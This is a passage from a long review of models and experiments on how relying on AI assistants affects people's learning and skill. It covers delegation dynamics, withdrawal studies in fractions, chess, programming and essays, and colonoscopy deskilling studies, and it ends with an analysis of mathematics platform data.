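If a learner always delegated the same share $p$ of her tasks, her skill would settle at $(1-p)/(1-p+\Delta p)$ wherever it began. With $\Delta = 2$ and 30% of tasks delegated, that is 0.54. When delegation responds to results, she almost always ends up either with perfect skill and delegating nothing, or with no skill and delegating everything.

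Between the extremes is a point at which she is exactly as good as the AI and her learning exactly offsets her forgetting:

$$\theta = \theta_a, \qquad p = \frac{1-\theta_a}{1-\theta_a+\Delta\theta_a}$$

Mathematicians call such a point a saddle. A learner who starts there stays there, but almost any small disturbance sends her towards one of the extremes. A curve through the saddle divides all possible starting points. Learners who begin even slightly above it, with more delegation, lose their skill, and those who begin even slightly below it reach full skill. The curve rises with skill, so an expert can start out delegating more than a beginner without losing skill.

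A better AI lowers this curve and so enlarges the low-skill region. At every level of skill, it gives the learner more reason to delegate. Extra delegation leaves her with less skill, which increases what she gains from delegating. Everyone who would have lost her skill with the weaker AI also loses it with the stronger one, as do some who would have kept it. For any learner who delegates at all, some level of AI skill below 1 is high enough to put her in the low-skill region.

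### One learner with and without the AI

Huang and Vishnoi use default values of 0.5 for the AI's skill, 2 for $\Delta$ and 3 for $\kappa$, with a learner who starts with a skill of 0.4 and delegates 30% of her tasks. Without AI, her initial loss is 0.36. With AI, her loss is still 0.36 on the tasks she does herself but 0.25 on those she delegates, so the AI immediately lowers her average loss to 0.327.

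But at a skill of 0.4, the dividing curve is at a delegation share of about 0.24, and she starts above it. In the numerical solution, her skill rises to about 0.43, starts to fall when she delegates about 40% of her tasks, and eventually approaches zero. Without AI, the same learner keeps improving, and by the time her skill reaches about 0.44 she produces better work than her assisted counterpart, although she is still less skilled than the AI.

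The assisted learner's loss settles at 0.25, the AI's own loss, and never returns to 0.36, because she ends up delegating everything. Her assisted results alone would show a clear improvement on her starting point over the years. The damage appears only in a comparison with a learner who had no AI, or in a test without AI, where her loss would be close to 1.

Adding a term for the value of skill can prevent this outcome. Huang and Vishnoi add a fixed penalty to each delegated task, which they say could represent a training objective that rewards practice. When the learner decides how much to delegate, the penalty has the same effect as lowering the AI's skill. In the default case, a penalty of 0.11 is equivalent to lowering the AI's skill from 0.5 to 0.4. The saddle point then moves to a skill of 0.4 and a delegation share of 0.43. The learner, who delegates 30%, is now below the dividing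 curve and reaches full skill.

### What the two-outcome result depends on

In the model, anyone who practises without AI eventually becomes perfect at the task, but most people who practise chess or translation do not. Suppose that practice alone could take the learner only to a skill of 0.45. Her loss would settle at 0.30, which is worse than the 0.25 she gets by delegating everything. With the AI, she would still lose her unaided skill, but her work would be better in the long run. The claim that AI always leads to worse results in the end therefore depends on people being able to surpass it, which becomes harder to assume as AI improves.

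The main equations also assume that a learner gets nothing from delegated work and that her skill can fall to zero. In a variant, she learns from the AI's output with strength $\beta$, and under full delegation her skill settles at $\beta\theta_a/(\beta+\Delta)$. If $\beta$ equalled $\Delta$, the strength of forgetting, that would be half the AI's skill. This variant matters most for training, because an assistant that explains its answers presumably has a higher $\beta$ than one that doesn't. It is also the only part of the model that includes anything like teaching by the assistant. Otherwise the AI's behaviour is fixed, and only the learner makes choices.

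Huang and Vishnoi also found two extremes in other variants, such as noisy feedback and several skills at once, though some of these results come only from simulation. If the learner overestimates the AI, the low-skill region grows. If the AI improves over time, the dividing curve can move past a learner who was on the safe side.

They describe the model as a guide to qualitative behaviour and did not fit it to data, so its default values for forgetting and adjustment are not estimates of how people behave. They recommend estimating a learner's skill by giving her randomly chosen tasks to do without AI, because in her ordinary work she may do only the easy tasks herself.

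### Stronger assistance and lower output

A stronger AI can also reduce output without trapping anyone at an extreme. *Human-AI Productivity Paradoxes* (Aouad, Lykouris and Zhong, 2026) models a worker who chooses how much effort to put into each task. Her output depends, with diminishing returns, on the sum of her effort and a contribution that her skill and the AI make together. She adds effort until the extra output is no longer worth the extra effort, so she puts in less when the AI contributes more.

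If a worker's skill never changes, a more capable AI that always works cannot reduce her output. But Aouad and colleagues also let skill depend on effort. Workers gain a level of skill at a rate that rises with their effort, and lose one at a constant rate as they forget.

This example uses their model with invented numbers. A skilled worker's skill contributes 1 unit to a task and an unskilled worker's contributes nothing. Output equals total input up to 1, and each further unit adds only 0.5. Each unit of effort lowers a worker's payoff by 0.8, so workers put in just enough to bring total input to 1. Unskilled workers become skilled at a rate of 0.05 plus their effort, and skilled workers lose their skill at a rate of 1.

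| Contribution of the AI | Effort of an unskilled worker | Share of workers who are skilled in the long run | Average output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 51% | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 35% | 1.09 |
| 1.0 | 0 | 5% | 1.02 |
| 1.5 | 0 | 5% | 1.27 |

When the AI's contribution rises from 0.5 to 1.0, average output falls because far fewer workers are skilled. Unskilled workers still produce 1.00 each, and skilled workers produce 1.50 instead of 1.25. Aouad and colleagues compare this to Simpson's paradox, in which a trend that holds within every group reverses when the groups are combined. A developer who tested both AIs on the same workers on the same day would find that the stronger one did at least as well with every worker.

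The decline happens only if workers forget quickly enough and a small increase in assistance slows their learning by proportionally more than it improves the output of skilled workers. Aouad and colleagues expect the decline with recently learned, advanced skills, such as using a new programming library, rather than with basic skills that people rarely lose. The decline disappears if effort doesn't affect skill. In that case, a reward for one conversation is safe because what happens now doesn't change the user's next state.

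Output is highest in the last row of the table, although hardly anyone is skilled. Someone who cared only about results with the AI would choose that row, and would be right if the AI were always available. If people had to do a tenth of the tasks without it, the comparison could change, as in the break-even case.

In this model, unlike Huang and Vishnoi's, every worker can move up or down in skill, so the long-run share of skilled workers doesn't depend on where they began. This difference matters to a developer who discovers a harmful effect late. If skill recovers when the assistant changes, the harm lasts only until someone corrects the mistake, but if early use determines people's long-run skill, the first conversations deserve the most care.

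An AI that sometimes fails can reduce output even when skill is fixed. Suppose a worker with no skill can produce an output of 1 by doing a whole task herself, but the effort is as bad for her as losing 0.3 units of output. She must decide whether to make the effort before she knows whether the AI has worked. If the AI does the task correctly 60% of the time, she does it herself, and her output is 1. If the AI is right 80% of the time, the effort is no longer worthwhile, so she relies on the AI and her average output falls to 0.8. This loss appears within a single task, so a one-conversation reward based on the final result would include it.

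Aouad and colleagues also consider workers who differ in how well they can check the AI's output. Skilled workers notice failures and put in effort when needed, which helps them keep their skill. Unskilled workers can't tell when the AI has failed and may stop making an effort. The workforce can then split into a highly skilled group and an unskilled one, with few people in between.

### Users who plan ahead

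Both models so far assume that people ignore how today's choices affect their skill, although Aouad and colleagues report that output can still fall when workers look ahead. If users do take the future into account, there is a good argument for leaving the reward unchanged. A user who knows what she would lose by delegating will ask for an explanation when the skill is worth more to her than having the answer, and for the answer otherwise. She has already weighed the long run in deciding what to ask for, so the assistant only has to do it well.

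Fudenberg and Levine's August 2026 working paper, *Taking the Easy Way Out*, makes part of this argument precise. In their model, a junior researcher chooses in each period between a quick project with an immediate payoff and a long project with a larger payoff in the next period. She can work alone or hand the project to an AI. While she is unskilled, the AI is more likely to succeed than she is, but only working alone can make her skilled. She maximises her current payoff plus the discounted value of her next state, as in Bellman's equation.

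If she has no trouble resisting temptation, giving her access to the AI cannot make her worse off, because she will use it only when it is worth the lost learning. How much she uses it depends on how much she cares about the future. For a long project of a given value, she uses the AI while unskilled if her discount factor is below a certain threshold, but not if it is above.

Even someone who cares about the future as much as the present may do better by never learning a skill. Suppose the researcher succeeds half the time when unskilled and always when skilled, while the AI succeeds 80% of the time. In each period of working alone, she has an even chance of becoming skilled if she is unskilled, and an even chance of losing her skill if she is skilled. Working alone, she would succeed 75% of the time in the long run, so she does better by using the AI indefinitely. An objective that always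 rewarded unaided competence would make her worse off.

This defence of single-conversation rewards requires users to know how delegation affects their skill, but research that Mitchell and colleagues cite suggests that many misjudge their own dependence. It also requires the assistant to offer both an answer and a lesson. Fudenberg and Levine note that their model does not distinguish between forms of AI, so it cannot represent a tutor.

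### When temptation is costly

Fudenberg and Levine then assume that resisting temptation itself lowers the researcher's utility, by an amount that grows with the square of the gap between the best immediate payoff available and the one she accepts. Because the AI raises the best immediate payoff, it makes long projects harder to stick to, even if she never uses it.

An impatient researcher may give long projects to the AI and stay unskilled, or give up long projects and use the AI for quick ones. She may also switch to quick projects but do them herself, because just having the AI available makes waiting too unpleasant. This last effect disappears if the discomfort of resisting grows in proportion to the gap.

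More surprisingly, the AI can lead her to become skilled when she otherwise would not. The following numbers are invented but meet the conditions Fudenberg and Levine derive. A successful quick project is worth 1, and a successful long project is worth 4 in today's terms. The success rates are the same as before, but she now keeps any skill she gains. Resisting temptation lowers her utility by 3.7 times the square of the gap.

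Without AI, an unskilled researcher who works on long projects gets $0.5 \times 4 - 3.7 \times 0.5^2$, or about 1.08 per period. If she were skilled, a quick project would be certain to yield 1, and resisting it would reduce her payoff from a long project to $4 - 3.7 = 0.3$. She would therefore do quick projects and get 1, which is less than 1.08, so she stays unskilled.

When the AI arrives, she can always get an immediate payoff of 0.8, and remaining unskilled becomes less attractive. A long project done with the AI is now worth $0.8 \times 4 - 3.7 \times 0.8^2$, or about 0.83, and a quick one done with it is worth 0.8. If she is patient, she works alone, becomes skilled and gets 1 per period, which leaves her more skilled but worse off than she would be without the AI.

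This result depends on the model's assumption that skilled people face stronger temptation than unskilled ones, and a developer would need evidence for that assumption before relying on the result. If the result holds, it would affect how a developer builds the value term, because a term based only on how well the researcher works alone would count the AI's arrival as a benefit to her, even though she gets less out of her work than before.

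## Experiments that take the assistant away

The changes in skill in the break-even case were invented. Researchers can estimate real ones with a withdrawal test, in which they randomly assign people to work with or without an assistant and then give everyone similar work to do alone. Apart from chance, the groups differ only in whether they had the assistant, so a gap in their unaided results is an effect of having had it.

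Because tests use different scales, researchers often divide the gap by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely scores spread around their average. If scores follow a bell curve, a gap of −0.20 standard deviations, usually written d = −0.20, means that the average person who had the assistant scored lower than about 58% of the people who never had it.

### Fractions with GPT-5, then without it

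Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, ran three experiments with 1,222 adults in the United States. In the first, 354 people worked through twelve fraction problems that progressed from one step, such as $5/6 - 1/3$, to three. A little over half had GPT-5 in a sidebar. Liu and colleagues had given it every problem and solution beforehand, so a participant who typed "answer?" got the right answer at once. They then removed the sidebar, and everyone did three more problems alone. Participants who had been given access to GPT-5 solved 57% of these, compared with 74% for those who had worked alone throughout (d = −0.45).

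Part of this gap probably comes from how Liu and colleagues excluded participants. They dropped anyone who failed an attention check or solved fewer than three of the twelve practice problems. Someone bad at fractions could pass this filter by copying from GPT-5, but not by working alone. The filter therefore removed 43 of the 163 people in the control group and only 6 of the 191 in the AI group, which left more weak participants in the AI group. If everyone dropped would have scored zero on the test, the average for everyone originally assigned would be about 55% in both groups. The filter could therefore account for the whole gap, though only under that extreme assumption.

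Liu and colleagues acknowledged the problem and repeated the experiment with 667 people. Everyone started with three one-step problems without help, and the researchers dropped anyone who failed all three or failed the attention check. They also gave the control group a sidebar of worked solutions they had already seen, then removed it before the test so that both groups lost an aid. The share of people dropped was now almost equal (12% with AI and 13% without). The AI group solved 71% of the test problems and the control group 77% (d = −0.20, 95% CI −0.36 to −0.03). This gap was about a third of its earlier size. About four of the six points would remain even if everyone dropped had scored zero.

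As a check, Liu and colleagues counted only people who had solved all three opening problems, and found 78% against 85%. The group sizes they give for this check do not quite add up (dropping 173 of 318 people leaves 145, not 140), but the error is too small to explain the seven-point gap. One of the three test problems, $(2/3 + 1/4) \times 3/5$, had already appeared during practice, so people who had worked it out themselves a few minutes earlier had an advantage on it that might not carry over to new problems.

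In the remaining experiment, 201 people answered questions about pairs of short texts from practice material for a US college entrance test. They answered the first five with or without GPT-5 and the last three alone. On the last three, the AI group got 76% right and the control group 89% (d = −0.42). The estimate is imprecise because only 168 people remained after exclusions (confidence interval −0.73 to −0.11).

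### Giving up sooner

Participants could skip any problem, and Liu and colleagues told them that wrong answers carried no penalty. The researchers therefore treated skipping as a decision not to try and used it to measure persistence. The AI group skipped more test problems than the control group in the first experiment (20% versus 11%) and in the reading experiment (8% versus 1%). In the larger fractions experiment, the rates were 10% and 7%, a difference that chance could easily produce (p = 0.24). The evidence that AI makes people give up is therefore weaker than the evidence that it lowers their scores.

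Skipped problems counted as unsolved, so some of the lower scores came from people giving up. In each experiment, the difference in skipping was about half the difference in solving, so skipped problems accounted for at most about half of the missing correct answers. The rest came from wrong answers.

Persistence matters beyond the test because someone who gives up sooner also practises less. Liu and colleagues suggest two reasons why AI might weaken it. People who have just watched a machine finish a problem in seconds may feel that the same problem takes too long by hand. They may also miss the chance to learn what they can do themselves. The experiments tested neither idea. A simpler explanation may be that participants received a fixed payment however many problems they solved, so they lost nothing by skipping. A student whose grade depended on the answer might try harder.

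### Why hints may not be safer than answers

At the end of the larger fractions experiment, Liu and colleagues asked the AI group how they had used GPT-5.

| Use of the AI | People | Test problems solved | Test problems skipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mainly for answers | 189 | 65% | 13% |
| For hints or clarification | 82 | 76% | 5% |
| Not at all | 37 | 89% | 7% |
| No AI available (control group) | 277 | 77% | 7% |

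Liu and colleagues randomly assigned only access to the AI, and participants chose how to use it, so the results do not establish that answers harm people and hints do not. The people who ignored the AI solved 89% of the test problems, while the control group solved 77% after doing the same practice without AI. An assistant they hardly used cannot have taught them fractions, so they were probably better at fractions, or more motivated, from the start. The people who asked for answers may likewise have been weaker or less interested.

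Liu and colleagues found no significant difference between these groups on the three opening problems. But those were easy, one-step problems, which do little to tell apart people who can solve harder ones and people who can't. To find out whether hints are safer, an experimenter would have to assign some people an assistant that gives only hints.

### A plain tutor and one that gives hints

*Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, by Hamsa Bastani and colleagues, describes an experiment of this kind with nearly a thousand pupils at a Turkish high school. A revised version appeared in *PNAS* in 2025. According to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*, about fifty classes took part in autumn 2023, in four ninety-minute sessions that covered roughly 15% of the term's mathematics. In each session, pupils practised material from earlier lessons and then sat an exam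 without help.

Some pupils practised with only their notes and textbook. Others also had GPT Base, a chat window much like ChatGPT, or GPT Tutor, which used the same model with extra instructions. According to Knowledge at Wharton, GPT Tutor drew on input from teachers and guided pupils with hints instead of giving them answers.

Practice scores were 48% higher with GPT Base than without AI, and 127% higher with GPT Tutor. In the exam, pupils who had used GPT Base scored 17% lower than the control group, who had practised without AI. Pupils who had used GPT Tutor did about as well as the control group.

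GPT Base left pupils worse at the subject, but a developer who scored only the practice would conclude that it was much better than no assistant. Practice scores also overstated the benefit of GPT Tutor, whose users did more than twice as well as the control group while they had it but showed no detectable gain in the exam. GPT Tutor's restraint came from its instructions, although developers can also train tutors by reinforcement learning.

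### Programmers and essay writers

Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin (2026) asked 52 software engineers, most of them early in their careers, to complete tasks using a Python library that was new to them, with or without an AI assistant. On a quiz immediately afterwards, those with the assistant averaged 50% and the others averaged 67%. Fan (2026), in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*, reports this gap as 0.74 standard deviations. With so few participants, the real gap could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.2 to 1.3.

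The AI group did not finish significantly faster, so on average these engineers learned less without saving much time. In the screen recordings Shen and Tamkin studied, engineers who handed over the coding tended to learn least, while those who used the assistant to understand the code learned most of what the group without AI did. Like Liu and colleagues' answer-seekers, the engineers chose how to use the assistant, so the recordings cannot establish that delegation caused the difference.

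Nataliya Kosmyna and colleagues at MIT (2025) measured brain activity instead of test results. They recorded it with electrodes while 54 people wrote essays over three sessions with ChatGPT, a search engine or neither. In a fourth session, former ChatGPT users wrote without it and people who had written unaided used it. The former ChatGPT users showed weaker connections between brain regions than people who had practised unaided had shown. But only 18 people returned for this session, and only about half of them were former ChatGPT users. Because one or two unusual people could change such a result, and because brain connectivity does not measure how well someone writes, the experiment is of little use for estimating a loss of skill.

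### A button that reveals the best chess move

Stefanos Poulidis of the business school INSEAD ran a longer experiment with Hamsa Bastani and Osbert Bastani. More than 200 members of chess clubs trained on an app for twelve weeks, alongside their usual coaching, and played against a chess engine set to their level. According to *AI-Enabled Chess Training*, a description of the platform, the app alerted every player when a position contained an especially good move, without revealing the move. Afterwards it either confirmed that the player had found the move or showed it with an explanation. The only difference between the groups was that some players could also press a button to see the best move at any time.

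Poulidis reports in *How On‑Demand AI Assistance Undermines Learning* (INSEAD Knowledge) that players without the AI help button improved by 64%, while players with it improved by 30%. The loss came mainly from asking for help with positions that were hard for the player but within reach. Help with very easy or very difficult positions made little difference. Players with the button also completed 24% fewer training games, so they practised less and also thought less in each game. They had an early advantage in training, but the other players eventually caught up there too.

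These players' behavior also bears on the argument that users will look after their own long-run interests. They requested help about five times per game in the first week and eleven times in the twelfth, although many reported that the help spoiled their sense of accomplishment and that they relied on it too much. Fudenberg and Levine's patient researcher, who easily resists temptation, would have stopped asking for it. Players who had spent more time on chess before the experiment were harmed less, but being better at chess offered no protection.

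The experiment showed that help on demand was worse than help timed by the app. It had no group without AI, so it cannot show whether either was better or worse than ordinary practice. Average skill rose in both groups.

### Experiments that found gains or no harm

Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, found the opposite effect with an ordinary chatbot. They gave 211 students at Middlebury College in Vermont up to 35 minutes to learn about blockchain, carbon capture or gene editing and to write an essay on it. In half of the sessions, students could use any AI tool and received a ChatGPT account. In the others, they could use only traditional resources such as web searches, and supervisors watched for cheating. All students then took a short test without AI. About a week later, they took a longer one with new questions and wrote another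 essay, again without AI.

Students with AI access scored 6.7 percentage points higher on the first test than the control group, which averaged 56.3%. That is a gain of 0.27 standard deviations, with a plausible range from almost zero to about 0.5. A week later they still scored 5.1 points higher, or 76% of the original gain. This is also 0.27 standard deviations, because scores varied less on the later test. Only about two-thirds of the students with access used AI, so Contractor and Reyes estimate a larger immediate effect, 0.40 standard deviations, for students who used it because they were given access.

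Students in the AI group were more likely to cheat on the first test, but Contractor and Reyes estimate that cheating explains at most a third of the immediate gain. Total study time hardly changed, but students with AI spent less of it writing and more reading and searching. They also enjoyed the task more. Students in the lowest quarter by grades or entrance test scores gained very little.

Contractor and Reyes also used a language model to sort the AI users' chat logs. About half of the users mainly asked for explanations, and about a third mainly had ChatGPT do the work. While AI was available, the delegators' essays scored 0.54 standard deviations above the control group's, while the essays of those who asked for explanations scored only 0.05 above. A week later, the delegators scored 0.02 above the control group and those who asked for explanations scored 0.22 above. A grader who saw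 only the first essays would have rewarded the delegators. But the later advantage for students who asked for explanations is too imprecise to be sure of, and students again chose how to use the tool.

Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues (2026), in *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?*, tested 1,174 adults in Argentina. Each received an email from a fictional boss about a business problem, and had to use a report to find the cause and then propose a solution. Half, chosen at random, had an assistant built on GPT-4.1. The assistant raised scores by 1.24 standard deviations for people with less education and 0.83 for people with more, which closed three-quarters of the gap between the two groups.

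Immediately afterwards, everyone answered questions about the same problem without the assistant. Among people with less education, those who had been given AI scored 0.17 standard deviations higher than the control group. The gain among people with more education was 0.07, which could easily be due to chance. Earlier use of AI did no harm on average in either group. But nobody had to solve a new problem. The whole gain came from a question on which participants had to restate the cause of the problem, which the assistant had already helped more of them find. Remembering a correct diagnosis is useful but different from being able to make one, so Cruces and colleagues call the effect carry-over rather than learning.

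Within the AI group, among people who asked for help with most of the task, those who spent longer than average on it wrote replies of about the same quality as those who finished quickly. But they scored about two-thirds of a standard deviation higher on the later questions. This is consistent with people retaining more when they pay more attention to the assistant's answer, but more conscientious people may simply have spent longer and remembered more.

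Karny and colleagues (2024) gave people AI assistance on a decision task that unfolded over time, then took it away. Trattner reports that people did better while they had the assistance, but that once they lost it, the researchers detected neither a loss of skill nor any learning from it. A small experiment can miss a real effect, so this result does not show that there was none.

### Explaining the different results

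| Experiment | People | Time of the unaided test | Effect of AI access, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues, larger fractions experiment | 585 | Minutes later | −0.20 |
| Liu and colleagues, reading | 168 | Minutes later | −0.42 |
| Bastani and colleagues, plain tutor | Nearly 1,000 in all groups | Same session | −0.19 |
| Shen and Tamkin | 52 | Straight afterwards | −0.74 |
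| Contractor and Reyes | 211 | One week later | +0.27 |
| Cruces and colleagues, less education | 520 | Minutes later | +0.17 |
| Cruces and colleagues, more education | 654 | Minutes later | +0.07 (not significant) |

These figures come from different tasks, products and comparison groups, so averaging them would not tell a developer how "AI" affects skill. Contractor and Reyes collected 22 other estimates from 13 randomised experiments and found an average gain of 0.18 standard deviations. But many experiments in this field use tutors that withhold answers or have other safeguards, so that average is a poor guide to the effect of an ordinary assistant.

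The best-supported explanation for the differences is that people learn less when the assistant does the thinking for them. Bastani and colleagues provide the strongest evidence, because they assigned the type of help at random. The chess experiment also supports it, since the button gave away moves that players could have found themselves. In a 968-person experiment that Fan describes, participants practised empathetic conversation themselves while an AI judged and guided them, and they improved by 0.98 standard deviations on most measures. Direct help is sometimes better, though. In a semester-long trial with 329 students that Fan also describes, the odds that a student revised her work were about three times as high after direct feedback as after prompts that only asked her to reflect. Beginners often did not know how to use the prompts.

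The Middlebury students show that an ordinary chatbot doesn't have to cause harm. Nearly half of the AI users there mainly asked for explanations, whereas 61% of the AI group in Liu and colleagues' larger fractions experiment mainly wanted answers. Fan distinguishes the interface an experimenter assigns from the share of the thinking the user does. A person can read hints passively or check a ready-made answer carefully. Randomising the interface measures its average effect on the people in that experiment, who may use it differently from people elsewhere.

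Control over the help might matter for the same reason. Liu and colleagues' participants and the chess players with the button could get an answer whenever they wanted one. The Middlebury students could too, yet they gained. Control seems harmful when the easiest request replaces the practice a person needs, which was true of asking to see a chess move but less true of asking for an explanation of gene editing.

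The task also determines what practice the AI replaces. People get better at fractions by doing fractions, so an assistant that does them removes the practice people learn from. The Middlebury students were tested on their knowledge of a topic, and AI mainly saved them time drafting an essay, some of which they spent reading. If the test had measured how well they could draft an essay, using AI might have hurt their results more, although the essays they wrote a week later were no worse than the control group's.

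Incentives differed too. Contractor and Reyes gave students a lottery ticket for each correct answer and told them beforehand that they would have to demonstrate what they had learned. Students had to stay for 50 minutes even if they finished early, so asking ChatGPT to do the work saved little time. Cruces and colleagues based part of the payment on the follow-up questions. Liu and colleagues paid a fixed amount, so participants earned the most per hour by finishing the problems as quickly as possible. Contractor and Reyes point out that students outside the laboratory often use AI to save time, and might learn less overall even if they learn more per minute. But motivation cannot explain everything, because the chess players wanted to improve and were still drawn to the button.

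Delay before the test is a less convincing explanation for why some experiments found gains and others losses. The gain at Middlebury lasted a week. In *ChatGPT as Cognitive Crutch* (2025), André Barcaui gave 120 students a surprise test 45 days after they had studied, and those who had used ChatGPT scored eleven percentage points lower than those who had studied traditionally. Both gains and losses can therefore last, but an immediate test may still give the wrong size. Practice that feels difficult often produces worse results at first and better retention later, so an early test can understate what people lose by avoiding it. It can also overstate the loss if people perform badly because they are annoyed at losing the assistant, and recover by the next day.

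### Missed learning and lost skill

Most of these experiments measured learning that people missed. Shen and Tamkin's engineers were new to the library, and the chess players kept improving. Liu and colleagues' participants had learned fractions at school, but the control group refreshed that knowledge by working through a dozen problems, which many in the AI group did not do. Trattner points out that people can do worse than those who practised without getting worse themselves. In a logic-puzzle experiment in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), for example, everyone improved, but people with easy access to AI seemed to improve least.

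In the study by Liu and colleagues, people who mainly asked for answers scored 11 percentage points lower on the final test than on the opening one. The two scores are not comparable, because the opening problems had one step and two of the three final problems had more. Ten minutes is also too short a time to forget how to add fractions. To detect atrophy, researchers would need equally difficult tests before and after, as in the spreadsheet example, with months of use in between.

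The short delays also make the results less useful to a developer doing a break-even calculation. If the six-point gap in the larger fractions experiment lasted, a person who later did 100 such problems alone would get about six more wrong because of a single fifteen-minute session. If the gap disappeared overnight, the session would have done her almost no harm. Liu and colleagues tested people only once, a few minutes after removing the assistant, so their data fit both possibilities.

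The experiments also don't cover the people who use assistants most. Fan notes that they mostly recruit students and beginners, while the usage records that AI companies publish come mainly from skilled workers and contain no tests of unaided competence. An accountant who has written her own formulas for fifteen years has more skill to lose than the Turkish pupils or the engineers working with a new library, and she may have enough skill to notice the loss.

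## What changes over weeks, months and years of use

A doctor who performs colonoscopies has much in common with the accountant with fifteen years of practice, but hospitals record how well the doctor does. During a colonoscopy, the doctor looks for and removes adenomas, which are growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. The adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations in which a doctor finds at least one adenoma. Hospitals use it to measure quality because higher rates are associated with better cancer prevention.

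### Polish doctors before and after AI

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced AI in late 2021. The software marks possible growths on the screen during a colonoscopy, and the centres used it on some days and not on others. The researchers compared 795 colonoscopies from the three months before AI was introduced with 648 from the three months after, all done without AI. The 19 doctors had an average of almost 28 years' experience. The doctors found an adenoma in 28.4% of patients before and 22.4% after, a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% CI 1.6 to 10.5).

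Every centre in the comparison adopted AI, so anything else that changed between autumn and winter could explain the fall. Patients in the second period were slightly younger, which should lower detection, and more of them were men, which should raise it. After Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for sex and for whether patients were over 60, the odds of finding an adenoma were still 31% lower. But for more than a third of the patients, they didn't know the reason for the examination. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, treats the result as an early signal and lists time trends, season and the mix of patients as other possible explanations.

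Some of the detail is also evidence against a general loss of skill. Doctors found as many advanced adenomas per examination as before, although these are too rare for the comparison to be precise. The doctors had also used AI for only a few months. The study's records include 734 examinations with AI, about 39 for each doctor, and the doctors probably did others in a screening trial that the centres had joined. This much use seems unlikely to undo 28 years of practice, and a change in how the doctors searched is more plausible.

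Two letters to the journal suggested what that change might be. Asaf Levartovsky and Uri Kopylov pointed to an eye-tracking study in which doctors' eyes travelled less far across the screen when AI was on, as if waiting for it to mark something. Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter with the same title as the original study, preferred the term "skill reallocation". They suggested that if AI reliably spots growths, doctors may watch each frame less closely and concentrate more on exposing the whole bowel lining. They thought this harmful only if hospitals let doctors lose the skills they need without AI, and they recommended regular practice with it switched off. Still, a lower detection rate harms patients examined without AI, even if their doctors have become better at other things.

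In a reply printed with the letter by van de Sande and colleagues, three of the original researchers described their study as a source of hypotheses, not firm conclusions. They also pointed out that if using AI makes doctors worse without it, trials comparing doctors with and without AI will overstate its benefit. Budzyń and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 20 randomised trials in which AI raised detection by 8.1 points. If unaided detection in those trials had fallen by six points, the real gain would be only about two. This calculation combines unrelated studies and is only an illustration, but a company that tests an assistant by switching it on and off for the same users could overstate its benefit in the same way.

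### Norwegian doctors after the AI was gone

Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors as they worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. They measured the share of 5,013 examinations in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 mm, an outcome that does not require laboratory analysis.

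| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven with 100 to 1,000 earlier colonoscopies | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six with more than 1,000 | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

AI helped the less experienced doctors while they had it. Their average detection rate stayed above its starting level afterwards, but largely because the three doctors with the lowest rates before AI contributed 25 or fewer examinations each in the last period. When Pedersen and colleagues allowed for differences between doctors, almost none of the gain remained (odds ratio 1.03, 95% CI 0.79 to 1.34). This estimate does not adjust for the patients, who were older in the last period and less likely to have inflammatory bowel disease. The experienced doctors' results barely changed (odds ratio 0.93, CI 0.76 to 1.12). That interval excludes a fall as large as the Polish estimate of 0.69, though the two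 studies' intervals overlap.

This trial had no group without AI either. Doctors gain experience over two years, which could hide a loss. The less experienced group did only 476 examinations in the last period, which may be too few to detect a small change.

Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the harm may fade once doctors stop using AI. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days when Budzyń and colleagues measured their unaided work, whereas the Norwegians had stopped. The experienced Norwegians may also never have come to rely on software that didn't improve their results. If the harm fades, it should count for little in a value placed on the user's long-run skill, just as a quickly forgotten lesson did in the break-even case. It would still matter to people who switch between aided and unaided work in the same week, as many users of AI assistants do.

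### Eleven quarters of mathematics problems

In a much larger study of students, *Faster Completion, Less Learning*, Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues (2026) analysed 3.2 million records from 2015 to 2025 on ALEKS, a commercial mathematics-teaching platform. They could not see whether students used AI, so they compared word problems with graph problems. A student can paste a word problem into ChatGPT and copy back the answer in seconds, but a graph problem requires her to read a plot and move parts of it on the screen, which was much harder to hand over to AI.

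For each topic $j$ in each quarter $q$, they modelled the average logarithm of the time students spent:

$$\overline{\log(\text{time})}_{j,q} = \delta_j + \tau_q + \beta\,(S_j \times T_q)$$

Here $\delta_j$ allows for some topics taking longer than others, and $\tau_q$ for anything that affected all topics in a quarter. $S_j$ is 1 for word problems and 0 for graph problems, and $T_q$ counts the quarters since ChatGPT's release in late 2022. So $\beta$ measures how much more students sped up each quarter on word problems than on graph problems.

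College students took about 2.8% less time each quarter ($\beta$ = −0.0284), or 26.9% less over eleven quarters. The fall was 31.3% in high school and 9.0% in middle school, with no detectable change in grade 5 (about age ten). This pattern is consistent with AI use as the explanation, because older students have more freedom to use AI unsupervised. Before ChatGPT, college and high-school students had been getting slightly slower at word problems by comparison, so the fall did not continue an earlier trend.

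To check whether students had simply become better at word problems, Rismanchian and colleagues used 12.2 million response times from a placement test that colleges give on the same platform. Students' relative time on word problems fell by 11.6% without supervision but did not change with it.

The evidence on learning is thinner. One question in thirty on the placement test is assigned at random to check what students retain, and the analysis used 6,698 answers to these questions from supervised tests. Relative to graph questions, the odds of a correct answer to a word question fell by 25% over the eleven quarters (95% CI 2% to 44%), which would lower a 60% chance of answering correctly to about 53%. In unsupervised tests, the odds rose by 85%, which would raise a 60% chance to about 74%.

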